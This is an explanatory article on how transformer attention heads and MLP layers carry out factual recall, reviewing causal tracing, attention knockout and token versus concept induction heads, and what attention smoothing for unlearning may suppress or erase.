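# How attention links words and meanings to recalled facts in language models, and what flattening it does to memorised knowledge

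## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what word-level and meaning-level links are

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. As a by-product, the model can complete statements of fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it will usually continue with "Paris". Whatever it learned about the Eiffel Tower is stored in its weights, not in a table of towers and cities, and it retrieves the fact through a computation over the words of the prompt.

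Attention is the part of that computation that carries information from one word to another. If recall depends on attention, then flattening attention might stop a model from producing a fact, which would interest anyone who wants to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that flattening a model's attention to weaken "lexical-level and semantic-level associations" also removes memorised knowledge. Whether it erases the knowledge or only keeps the model from retrieving it depends on what attention computes and where the fact is stored.

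### One prompt, layer by layer

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, splits "Eiffel" into more than one token. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Each position in the text has one such vector from the first layer to the last, and the layers change it only by adding to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of it.

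In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Tower" can therefore take in "Eiffel" but not the later words about a city. The model predicts the answer at the last position, "of", by multiplying the final vector there by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give next-token probabilities. The vector at "of" initially encodes a preposition, and the model's layers must add the information that makes it produce "Paris".

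Each layer adds twice. First comes an attention layer, whose attention heads work in parallel, each with its own rule for which positions to read and what to copy from them. Then comes an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, an old name for this kind of small network), which transforms each position separately. To a vector $x$ it adds

$$\sum_u g(x \cdot p_u)\, m_u$$

where $p_u$ and $m_u$ are learned vectors and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each $p_u$ works as a pattern detector, and $m_u$ is what the layer adds when the pattern turns up. This is why many researchers treat MLP layers as a memory. A detector that responds to "Eiffel Tower" could add a vector that leans towards "Paris", "France" and "iron" all at once.

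Each block adds its output to a running total, and the last step multiplies that total by a matrix, so the final scores are a sum of one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a particular head raised the score of "Paris".

### Where a head reads and what it copies

For a single head, write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head's attention weight on a position $j$ (with $j \le i$) is

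$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and what the head adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O .$$

The four matrices $W$ come from training, and $d$ is the length of the head's internal vectors. The product $x_i W_Q$ is the query of position $i$, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$. When a query and a key match, the score $s_{ij}$ is high. The softmax then turns the scores into shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 1, their shares come to about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent. (Dividing the scores by a number above 1, the attention temperature, would bring those shares closer together.)

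Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads, while the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies. Because these weights are separate, a head may put nearly all its attention on "Tower" and copy only the information that a noun stood there. Another may give "Tower" a modest share of its attention and still add a vector long enough to decide the answer, because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A map of attention weights therefore shows where information could have come from, but not whether the head copied the fact.

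### From "Tower" to "Paris"

Researchers break a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (the city where it stands) and an attribute (Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the attribute.

*Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces almost exactly this prompt through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The model gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93, which fell to about 0.1 when the author added random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel". The author then restored the clean vectors one position and one layer at a time to see which would recover the answer. Restoring the last token of "Eiffel" at around layers 10 to 20, or the final token of the prompt from about layer 30 onwards, helped most. So by the upper layers, most of what the model needed from "Eiffel" had moved to the end of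 the prompt.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and ran it on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the prompt's last token.

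Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give attention a larger role in recall. They tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model already completed correctly. In their account, early MLP layers first add a great deal of information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the tokens this vector points to include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling a run of early MLP layers at that position cut the share of subject-related tokens by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent. Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the prompt's last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the vector there as a query to extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

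That last step helps select the right attribute as well as pass it on. At extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to, but first in what attention added. This pattern appeared in 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, so just under a third of correct answers were produced in some other way, or in a way that was harder to detect. Part of an answer may not depend on the subject at all. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend to the relation, largely ignore the subject, and raise a set of plausible attributes, including wrong ones. GPT-2 and GPT-J are also small by present standards, and larger models may not divide the work at the same depths.

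A model can also reproduce text word for word. GPT-2 XL continues "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia", and to do this it only needs to represent which word comes next, not what an encyclopedia is. Verbatim memorisation is tied to one string of words, whereas a model that can recall a fact should still recall it when the question is rephrased.

*Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* compared the two on about 40 prompts. Information passed from the noised token to the last one at roughly layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and layers 25 to 35 for factual statements. One possible explanation is that meaning takes longer to build than a phrase takes to look up, but the factual prompts also had more words between the noised token and the end, and the model found them harder. A few spot checks suggested that distance matters little. Difficulty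 was harder to rule out, and the paper does not treat the trend alone as proof that meaning is the cause.

Unlearning researchers score recitation and knowledge separately. The MUSE benchmark measures recitation by giving a model the opening of a passage and checking how closely its continuation overlaps with the original. It measures knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions about the contents with the correct answers. For a set of books, Zare Zade and colleagues report that a model trained on the passages scores 99.7 out of 100 for recitation and 47.1 for knowledge, while a model trained only on other passages scores 14.4 and 30.3. Training on the text therefore added about 85 points for recitation and 17 for knowledge. For news articles, with a different model, the gains are about 38 and 32. Recitation is evidently a poor guide to knowledge, and a method that stops recitation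 may leave much of the knowledge intact.

### Lexical-level and semantic-level associations

Zare Zade and colleagues use these two terms throughout their paper but define them only loosely, as "learned dependencies in attention weights between token representations". Neither this definition nor their experiments provide a way to distinguish lexical dependencies from semantic ones, since no test measures one kind while holding the other fixed. They do compare factual tokens (the answer words that carry the fact) with function tokens such as "is" and "the", but this only classifies the words in the answer and doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens.

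A lexical-level association can be read as a link that attention makes because of which word or token is at a position. A semantic-level association can be read as a link that attention makes because of what the representation at that position means, whatever the wording. This is an interpretation, and the paper uses the terms too loosely to confirm it in detail.

Suppose a head gives a high score to the token "Eiffel" wherever it occurs, and copies out something that favours "Paris". This link is lexical. It helps with sentences about the tower, but it would also favour "Paris" after "Gustave Eiffel was born in the city of", where the right answer is Dijon. In "The iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair is in the city of", the subject ends on "Fair", a word with no special tie to Paris. If a head reads "Paris" off the vector at that position, the link is semantic, because earlier layers must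 have identified the tower from the phrase and written that into the vector.

The attention formula permits both word-level and meaning-level links, because queries and keys are computed from $x_i$ and $x_j$, and what those vectors contain changes with depth. In the first layer, they contain little besides the token and its position, so links there can't depend on the meaning of a phrase. In later layers, the vectors mix information about the word and its context, and a single head may respond to both, so the difference between the two kinds of link is one of degree. Some links seem to be neither kind. For example, after about layer 8, GPT-2 XL gives a disproportionate share of its attention to the first token of the prompt, apparently because of its position.

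Distinguishing word-level links from meaning-level links requires two comparisons, one that changes what a word refers to while keeping the word, and one that changes the word while keeping what it refers to. Flattening provides neither, because it acts on all of a head's scores alike.

### Storage, route and output

If a model used to produce "Paris" and no longer does, the output alone can't show why. The weights that stored the fact may have changed. Or those weights may be intact, but the steps that lead from this prompt to the stored fact have changed. The model may also still retrieve the fact but have learned to answer "I don't know".

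Attention provides the route to stored facts, but some heads also appear to store facts themselves, alongside the MLP layers. In 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own value and output matrices link the subject to its attribute. Their check is approximate because it uses raw token vectors instead of the richer ones the head actually receives. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that these matrices in one head of GPT-2 small yield some capital cities when given only the initial vector of a country's name. The values and outputs in such a head are part of the store, while the queries and keys belong to the route.

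The architecture does not dictate how attention and MLP layers divide the work either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one transformer that spreads its attention evenly and uses an MLP layer to select the right attribute, and another that has no MLP layer and makes the selection with one attention head per relation. Both work in theory, so flat attention does not rule out recall in a network designed for it. This does not show that a trained model that has come to rely on sharp attention could still recall facts if its attention were flattened.

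In editing experiments, Meng and colleagues treat an MLP matrix as a memory and rewrite a single entry in it, for instance to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Even a successful edit leaves some doubt about where the original fact was stored. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and others that edits can succeed in places other than those where tracing locates the fact.

Raising a model's attention temperature without further training affects only the route to a fact. The weights stay the same, so setting the temperature back to 1 restores the original behaviour. Training a second model to imitate the flattened one does change weights, but not necessarily the ones that held the fact.

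Such training is a form of unlearning, which tries to stop a trained model from showing chosen knowledge without the expense of retraining it from scratch. It uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one that rewards forgetting on the first set and one that penalises damage on the second. The simplest forgetting loss raises the model's error on the forget set, which can destroy its ability to use language as well as its recall of the facts. Other methods train the model to give a fixed reply such as "I do not know". Ideally, the result matches a model retrained without the forget set.

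A low loss on the forget set can mean that a fact has been either suppressed or erased. Under suppression, the model no longer produces the fact, but the weights still hold it and some other procedure can recover it, perhaps a reworded question or a little further training on unrelated text. Under erasure, the weights no longer hold the fact, and no such procedure does better than it would on a model that never learned it. Zare Zade and colleagues use "suppress" and "erase" for the same result. Their formal definition of forgetting requires only that the probability of the factual token fall below a threshold, which can happen under either suppression or erasure. A single successful recovery, checked against a model that never learned the fact, is enough to establish suppression. A failed recovery may only mean that the method was too weak, so the case for erasure depends on how many good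 attempts have failed.

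## Measuring and cutting attention between the subject and the answer

Flattening attention can stop a model from producing a fact only if producing it depends on attention. One way to check this is to record attention while the model answers questions, then compare right answers with wrong ones. This method shows a correlation at best, because it doesn't change the model. A more direct test is to cut attention between the subject and the answer and measure the effect on the answer.

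### Attention as a predictor of correct answers

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. The question of when Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, his name, which is also the subject of the fact. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two. The researchers tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Meta's open model family, on more than 40,000 such prompts from ten datasets. Seven datasets have one constraint per prompt and cover birth years, founding years of football teams, film directors, singers, mother tongues, citizenships and headquarters. The other three have two.

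They recorded how much attention each head in each layer gave to the constraint from the last position of every prompt. When the constraint spanned several tokens, they took the highest value, because the last token isn't always the informative one. With "Kelly Oubre Jr.", most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". On the birth-year questions, accuracy rose with the total length of the vectors that attention carried from the player's name.

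They then trained a logistic regression, SAT Probe, to predict from the attention weights alone whether an answer would be right. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). On the single-constraint datasets, the probe scored between 0.70 and 0.98, while the language model's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Attention was the better predictor for mother tongues and citizenships at every model size, and confidence did as well or better on the other five datasets. With two constraints, the probe scored between 0.63 and 0.84.

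Even a probe with a good score can rate many wrong answers highly. The 7-billion-parameter model got only 18 per cent of the birth years right, and 47 per cent of the answers in the probe's top-rated fifth were wrong. The probe can also give any head a negative weight, so a high score means that attention differs before right and wrong answers, but not necessarily that right answers come with more attention.

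None of this shows that attention causes recall. Famous subjects appear more often in training text, so a model has probably memorised more about them, and it may attend more strongly to their names for the same reason. The data of Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit this explanation. Attention weights alone predicted a basketball player's popularity, measured by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Popularity alone predicted whether a model gave the correct birth year, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Strong attention may also be a result of what the model has already retrieved. A head computes its key from the subject's vector, and early layers may write more into that vector when the model has memorised more about the subject.

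Strong attention to the subject can also accompany wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the contribution that attention carries from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, it was large for both correct answers and wrong answers that drew on associations with the subject. It stayed low for wrong answers that had little to do with the subject. Attention to the subject seems to track how much the model relies on its associations with that subject, whether or not they lead to the right attribute.

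### Restoring states and cutting links

Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and then restores single clean vectors. It goes beyond correlation because it changes the model's vectors while the model runs. When Meng and colleagues restored the whole vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability rose by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what it had lost to the noise. This locates information that can partly restore the answer's probability, but it doesn't show which path the information takes from there.

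Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced, tests the path from the subject to the answer. The model first runs normally on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gives "Paris" a probability $p$. The experimenter then picks a layer and a window of layers around it, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL or five of the 28 in GPT-J, and stops the last position, "of", from attending to the subject positions in every head of those layers. Nothing else changes, so "is" and "in" can still attend to "Tower", and "of" can still attend to it in layers outside the window. The model runs again and gives "Paris" a new probability $p'$.

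The effect is measured as the relative change $(p' - p)/p$, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is a 60 per cent drop. Sliding the window from the bottom layers to the top shows how deep in the network the link matters. Repeating the procedure with the non-subject positions shows when information about the relation arrives.

To cut a link, the method sets its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. If $N$ is the last position and $B$ the set of blocked positions, the weights in the first blocked layer become

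$$a'_{Nj} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \in B, \qquad a'_{Nj} = \frac{a_{Nj}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} a_{Nb}} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The remaining weights grow because they must still sum to 1. If a head had given 90 per cent of its attention to the subject, knockout would give every other position ten times its former share. Knockout therefore removes what the head copied from the subject and amplifies what it copies from elsewhere, and the fall in probability reflects both.

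In both models, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the non-subject positions cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. The subject's last token matters most. When Geva and colleagues blocked every subject position in GPT-2 XL except that one, the model usually still made the same prediction. When they left only a different subject position open, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent.

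The experiments blocked attention across windows of layers because information can still cross in a neighbouring layer when the blocked range is too narrow. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation in one layer at a time had no significant effect, but blocking it in nine layers did. A window still leaves earlier layers open, so knockout can miss a link that the model used before the window began.

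Part of the 60 per cent drop has little to do with the subject. Blocking the prompt's first position hurts the prediction whatever token stands there, and in some prompts the subject comes first. With the first position left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 per cent, which is the safer figure for the subject link itself. Leaving it open also shrank the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, from about 20 per cent to under 5. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes a similar effect when GPT-2 small has to recall items from its prompt. Disturbing attention to the first token harmed recall across the whole sequence, while disturbing attention to most other positions harmed it only nearby. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token drew such consistently large attention weights that *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*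 (2026) leaves it out of the colour scale of its attention maps.

### Extracting the attribute

The order of the two drops fits the three-stage account of recall, in which the model enriches the subject's vector, passes the relation to the last position, and then extracts the attribute. To check the third stage, Geva and colleagues took the vector that attention adds at the last position in each layer and converted it into scores over the vocabulary. If the top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one extraction event, according to what the last position was blocked from attending to.

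| Blocked positions | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| All subject positions | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Only the subject's last token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All non-subject positions, including the last position itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All except the subject's last token and the last position | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| All except the first position | 0 | 0 |

Blocking attention to the subject cut extraction by more than half in GPT-2 XL and by almost two-thirds in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to everything except the subject reduced extraction by about as much, which makes sense if a head needs a query from the last position as well as information from the subject. Access to only the subject's last token and the last position was enough for extraction in 44 per cent of prompts.

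GPT-J fits this pattern less well. It reached only 35 per cent with those two positions, compared with 46 per cent with the subject positions alone. The first position may be responsible here too, since it stays open in the subject-only condition whenever the prompt begins with the subject.

Attention layers still ranked the right answer first in nearly a third of prompts when attention to the subject was blocked. Heads may sometimes predict a likely attribute from the relation, or a word between the subject and the end of the prompt may have picked up information about the subject and passed it on. MLP layers can also extract the answer. Their output at the last position ranked it first in 31 per cent of GPT-2 XL prompts and 41 per cent of GPT-J prompts.

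In GPT-2 XL, 150 attention heads have matrices that link a subject to the extracted attribute, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their matrices encode hundreds of associations. One head links "ito", the end of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, with "pitcher". Another links "van", from the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, with "Amsterdam", "Dutch" and "Holland". That association would presumably favour Amsterdam for many other people with "van" in their names.

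### Newer models and other architectures

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models from the same line of design. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models already predicted correctly. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further.

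They first repeated causal tracing. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the correct answer. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a large effect. The DeepSeek model built on LLaMA-8B followed the LLaMA pattern, so the difference seems to depend on the base model.

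A second test suggested the opposite. Choe and colleagues restored the clean state but kept one layer's attention or MLP output at its noisy value, choosing the layer where the effect was most concentrated. If the restored information had to pass through that output, the recovery should shrink. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fixing the MLP output removed 84 per cent of the recovery, and fixing the attention output removed 8 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, which supposedly relies less on early attention, fixing the attention output removed 31 per cent. They argue that attention can route information around a single blocked layer. That is plausible, but attention in GPT-2 XL can do the same, so it doesn't explain why Qwen's figure is lower.

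They put more trust in a third test, a knockout that sets all attention output, or all MLP output, at the subject's last token to zero for five layers in a row. They counted how many of the model's 50 top output tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention markedly reduced this count. LLaMA-3.2-3B was an exception among the non-Qwen models because it also depended on early attention, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The measure is loose, because an output can contain many words related to the subject and still miss the requested attribute.

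This knockout acts at the subject's last token, where early attention can bring in the rest of a name, such as "Eiffel" for "Tower". It does not cut the link between subject and answer. A larger role for attention at that token would change how Qwen builds the subject's vector, and so perhaps how it responds to smoothing in early layers, but it would not change the later extraction stage.

However, combining the pieces of a name can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen pattern persisted in causal tracing when every subject was a single token. If such a token opens the prompt, early attention at that position can read only the token itself, so any information it adds must come from the head's own value and output matrices. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP size, number of heads, type of attention, tokeniser and vocabulary, and none of these accounted for the difference. The apparently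 larger role of early attention in Qwen is worth investigating, but the evidence for it is mixed.

The later stages have held up better. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used knockout on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and a DeepSeek model built on LLaMA. They tested facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should lead to Juventus. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly for both years, and blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt.

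Blocking the subject's access to the year in early-to-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer, as did blocking the last position's access from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation's access had little effect. The order was the same in all four models, including Qwen. Information about the year therefore reaches the subject's vector before it reaches the last position, which fits the enrichment stage. But the last position also gets the year directly, and MLP layers in the upper part of the network turn that signal into a preference for the right club. The models used both routes for most questions, so attention did more than fetch a finished answer from the subject.

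Niwa and colleagues also looked at how the relation affects extraction. Changing the relation altered which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. They then removed only what the most relation-sensitive heads carried from the subject to the last position, and found that these heads causally support the right answer. They did not rescale the heads' other attention weights, which avoids the amplification that ordinary knockout causes.

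Other work points to the same two places in the prompt. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that early layers at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token matter most in every language model it tests, and that both attention and MLP layers are involved. Three LLaVA models, which join a language model to an image encoder, used only the late site when the subject was a picture, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats knockout with English and non-English prompts and finds similar drops for both groups in layers 10 to 20. The subject and relation share that range, so the result is better evidence for the two links than for the order in which they act.

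*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds that when a question has several right answers, both the subject and the answers already given affect the next one. The model has to recall the list and avoid repeating itself, so attention has to carry more than a single attribute.

A model can carry the link without softmax attention. Mamba is a family of state-space models, which carry information along the text in a running state. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and finds that cutting the flow from the subject to the final token in the later middle layers lowers the right answer's probability, as it does in GPT-2. Recall seems to require some route between the two positions, and in a standard transformer attention is the only one. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) made a cruder comparison, giving 200 questions about obscure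 facts to Pythia, a transformer, and to a Mamba model trained on the same data. Each model answered only three correctly, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference in recall.

Some current models, such as Qwen3.5, are harder to test because they combine softmax attention with linear attention, which merges all earlier tokens into one state of fixed size. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) omits knockout for Qwen3.5-2B because the linear-attention layers have no separate link to remove. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) analyses Qwen3.5-9B separately, tracking what each group of tokens adds to the state. The Mamba experiments suggest that such layers can be tested in principle, but so far the knockout evidence on recalled facts comes mostly from models with up to about 8 billion parameters and ordinary softmax attention.

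### What a needed link carries

If blocking a link makes the answer less likely, the model was using that link, at least for that prompt and in those layers. Blocking the link to the subject doesn't always have this effect. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts stated in the prompt, such as that a dog's name is Pepper. The model lost nothing when the last position couldn't attend to "dog" in the question, but it lost 59 per cent of what the prompt had added when that position couldn't attend to "Pepper" in the last layers. The test had only seven items, but the contrast suggests that the subject link matters when the model has to recall a fact from its weights, not whenever a question names a subject.

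A link can also be necessary without carrying the answer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) removes single attention links in Qwen3-8B while the model copies a name from its prompt. Surrounding words had to attend to the name for later words to copy it, although most of those surrounding words didn't store the name. The experiment tests copying rather than recall from the weights, but the same caution applies to any knockout result.

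It is even harder to tell whether the subject link is lexical or semantic. Blocking attention to "Tower" removes all the information at that position at once, including which token it is, where it stands and what the phrase refers to, so the probability of "Paris" would fall whichever kind of link the model had used.

Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, before enrichment, and extraction fell by up to 50 per cent. Extraction therefore depends on more than the raw token. But enrichment could itself begin with a lookup of the word, and much of the lost extraction returned once the vectors had passed through a single layer. The "van" head suggests that some links are close to purely lexical, though the method behind that finding starts from raw token vectors, so it can detect only word-level links.

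The experiments on dates give the best evidence that the vector at the end of a subject's name contains more than the name. Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from a prompt about one year and put it into a prompt about another. The right answer for the first year became more likely, the one for the second year became less likely, and answers for other years hardly changed. The name was identical in both prompts, so the difference must have come from other information in the vector. A general "year" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Still, the model may have learned to combine a particular name with a particular number, rather than a meaning that survives rewording.

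A better test would repeat the knockout on a description of the subject. If blocking "Fair" in the World's Fair prompt reduced recall as much as blocking "Tower" in the usual one, the word at that position would be very unlikely to explain the drop. But standard knockout blocks every head in a layer together, so this test couldn't separate heads that respond to words from heads that respond to meanings.

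## Which heads carry words and which carry meanings

Researchers have to study attention heads individually to find out whether some respond to words and others to meanings. They have found the clearest division in copying, where a model repeats or translates text already in its prompt. For stored facts, the best-studied division is between heads that read from the subject and heads that read from the relation, which differs from the division between words and meanings.

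### Token heads and concept heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word appears early in a prompt. When "w" appears again, an induction head at the second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the score of "ax" as the next token. This works as well for gibberish as for English, because it depends only on which token came next last time.

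Translation can't work by moving along one token at a time, because the French for "potatoes" may take four tokens and the English only two. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word or name at once. They call these concept induction heads, and the familiar kind, which copy one token at a time, token induction heads.

To score a head, they write a prompt that contains some random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. After a line break come the same random tokens and only the first token of the name. They then make a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, except that one head's output at the last random token comes from the clean prompt. The head's concept copying score is

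$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head restored}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\Big)$$

where $C$ is the set of names and $c_2$ is the second token of the name $c$.

Measuring the second token of the name makes this a test for whole words. The head's output is restored just before the name begins again, so a head that copied only the next token would help the model predict "w". If the head also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it has probably passed on "waxwing" as a unit. The token copying score replaces the name with random tokens and measures how much the probability of the next token rises.

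Feucht and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 1,024 names from Meng and colleagues' set of factual statements. Few heads scored highly on both tests. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

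Individual heads have very small effects on this measure. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B scored about ten times as high as the next one, but it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011. The ranking is useful for choosing groups of heads to test, but it doesn't show that any one head does much copying alone.

Attention patterns support the division. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Across all heads in that model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the end of the name (0.44). Some heads did both. The third-strongest token head, for example, also attended to the ends of words, so it may copy whatever comes next, whether that is a token or a word.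 Concept heads also tended to spread their attention over several tokens of a name, which might make them less sensitive to flattening than token heads, though the study did not include a test of this.

### What a model loses without each kind

Feucht and colleagues then switched off groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. In some tasks, the models had to repeat the first list, which contained either English words or random tokens. In others, they had to translate the words into English from one of five languages, capitalise them, or give synonyms or antonyms. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts for each task.

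Switching off the top token heads in Llama-2-7B destroyed its ability to copy random tokens, but the model could still translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Switching off the top concept heads made it worse at those three tasks and left its copying of random tokens intact. The gap between translation and random copying was widest with about 80 concept heads off, out of 1,024 heads in the model. The model still copied English words accurately in both cases, because either kind of head can do it. Damage to one kind therefore need not stop a model from repeating meaningful text.

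With the top 32 token heads turned off, however, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been able to copy exactly. It left out "not without pleasure" and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people grasp a word's meaning but can't retrieve its spelling or sound. One patient read CANARY as "parrot". The comparison rests on selected examples, and 32 was the number of heads that produced the effect without stopping the copying altogether. The other models' versions of the Python code were wrong.

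A translation experiment gives better evidence that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers recorded the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept heads while it translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted these outputs into a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". This is one of the two comparisons needed to tell word-level links from meaning-level ones, because the meaning carried over even though every word had changed. The effect was strongest with the top 80 concept heads.

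The language of the answer seems to depend on other heads, called function vector heads, which carry information about which task the model is doing. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. Moving them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not change the output language. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head.

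The division is less clear in other models. Switching off concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also made it worse at copying random tokens, and switching off token heads in Pythia-6.9B made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the others had at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the best concept heads were token heads early in training, which fits that idea. The division in Llama-2-7B was also weaker for single-token words, where the next token and the next word are the same.

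### From copying to recall

All of these heads copy from the prompt. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" doesn't contain "Paris", so any role for these heads in recalling stored facts is an inference.

There are some reasons to connect concept heads with factual recall. Concept heads read from the end of a name, which is also where early layers gather information about a subject. Losing them can also damage translation, which depends partly on stored knowledge. To turn the French "saumons" into "salmon", for example, a model needs knowledge from its weights, because the English word isn't in the prompt.

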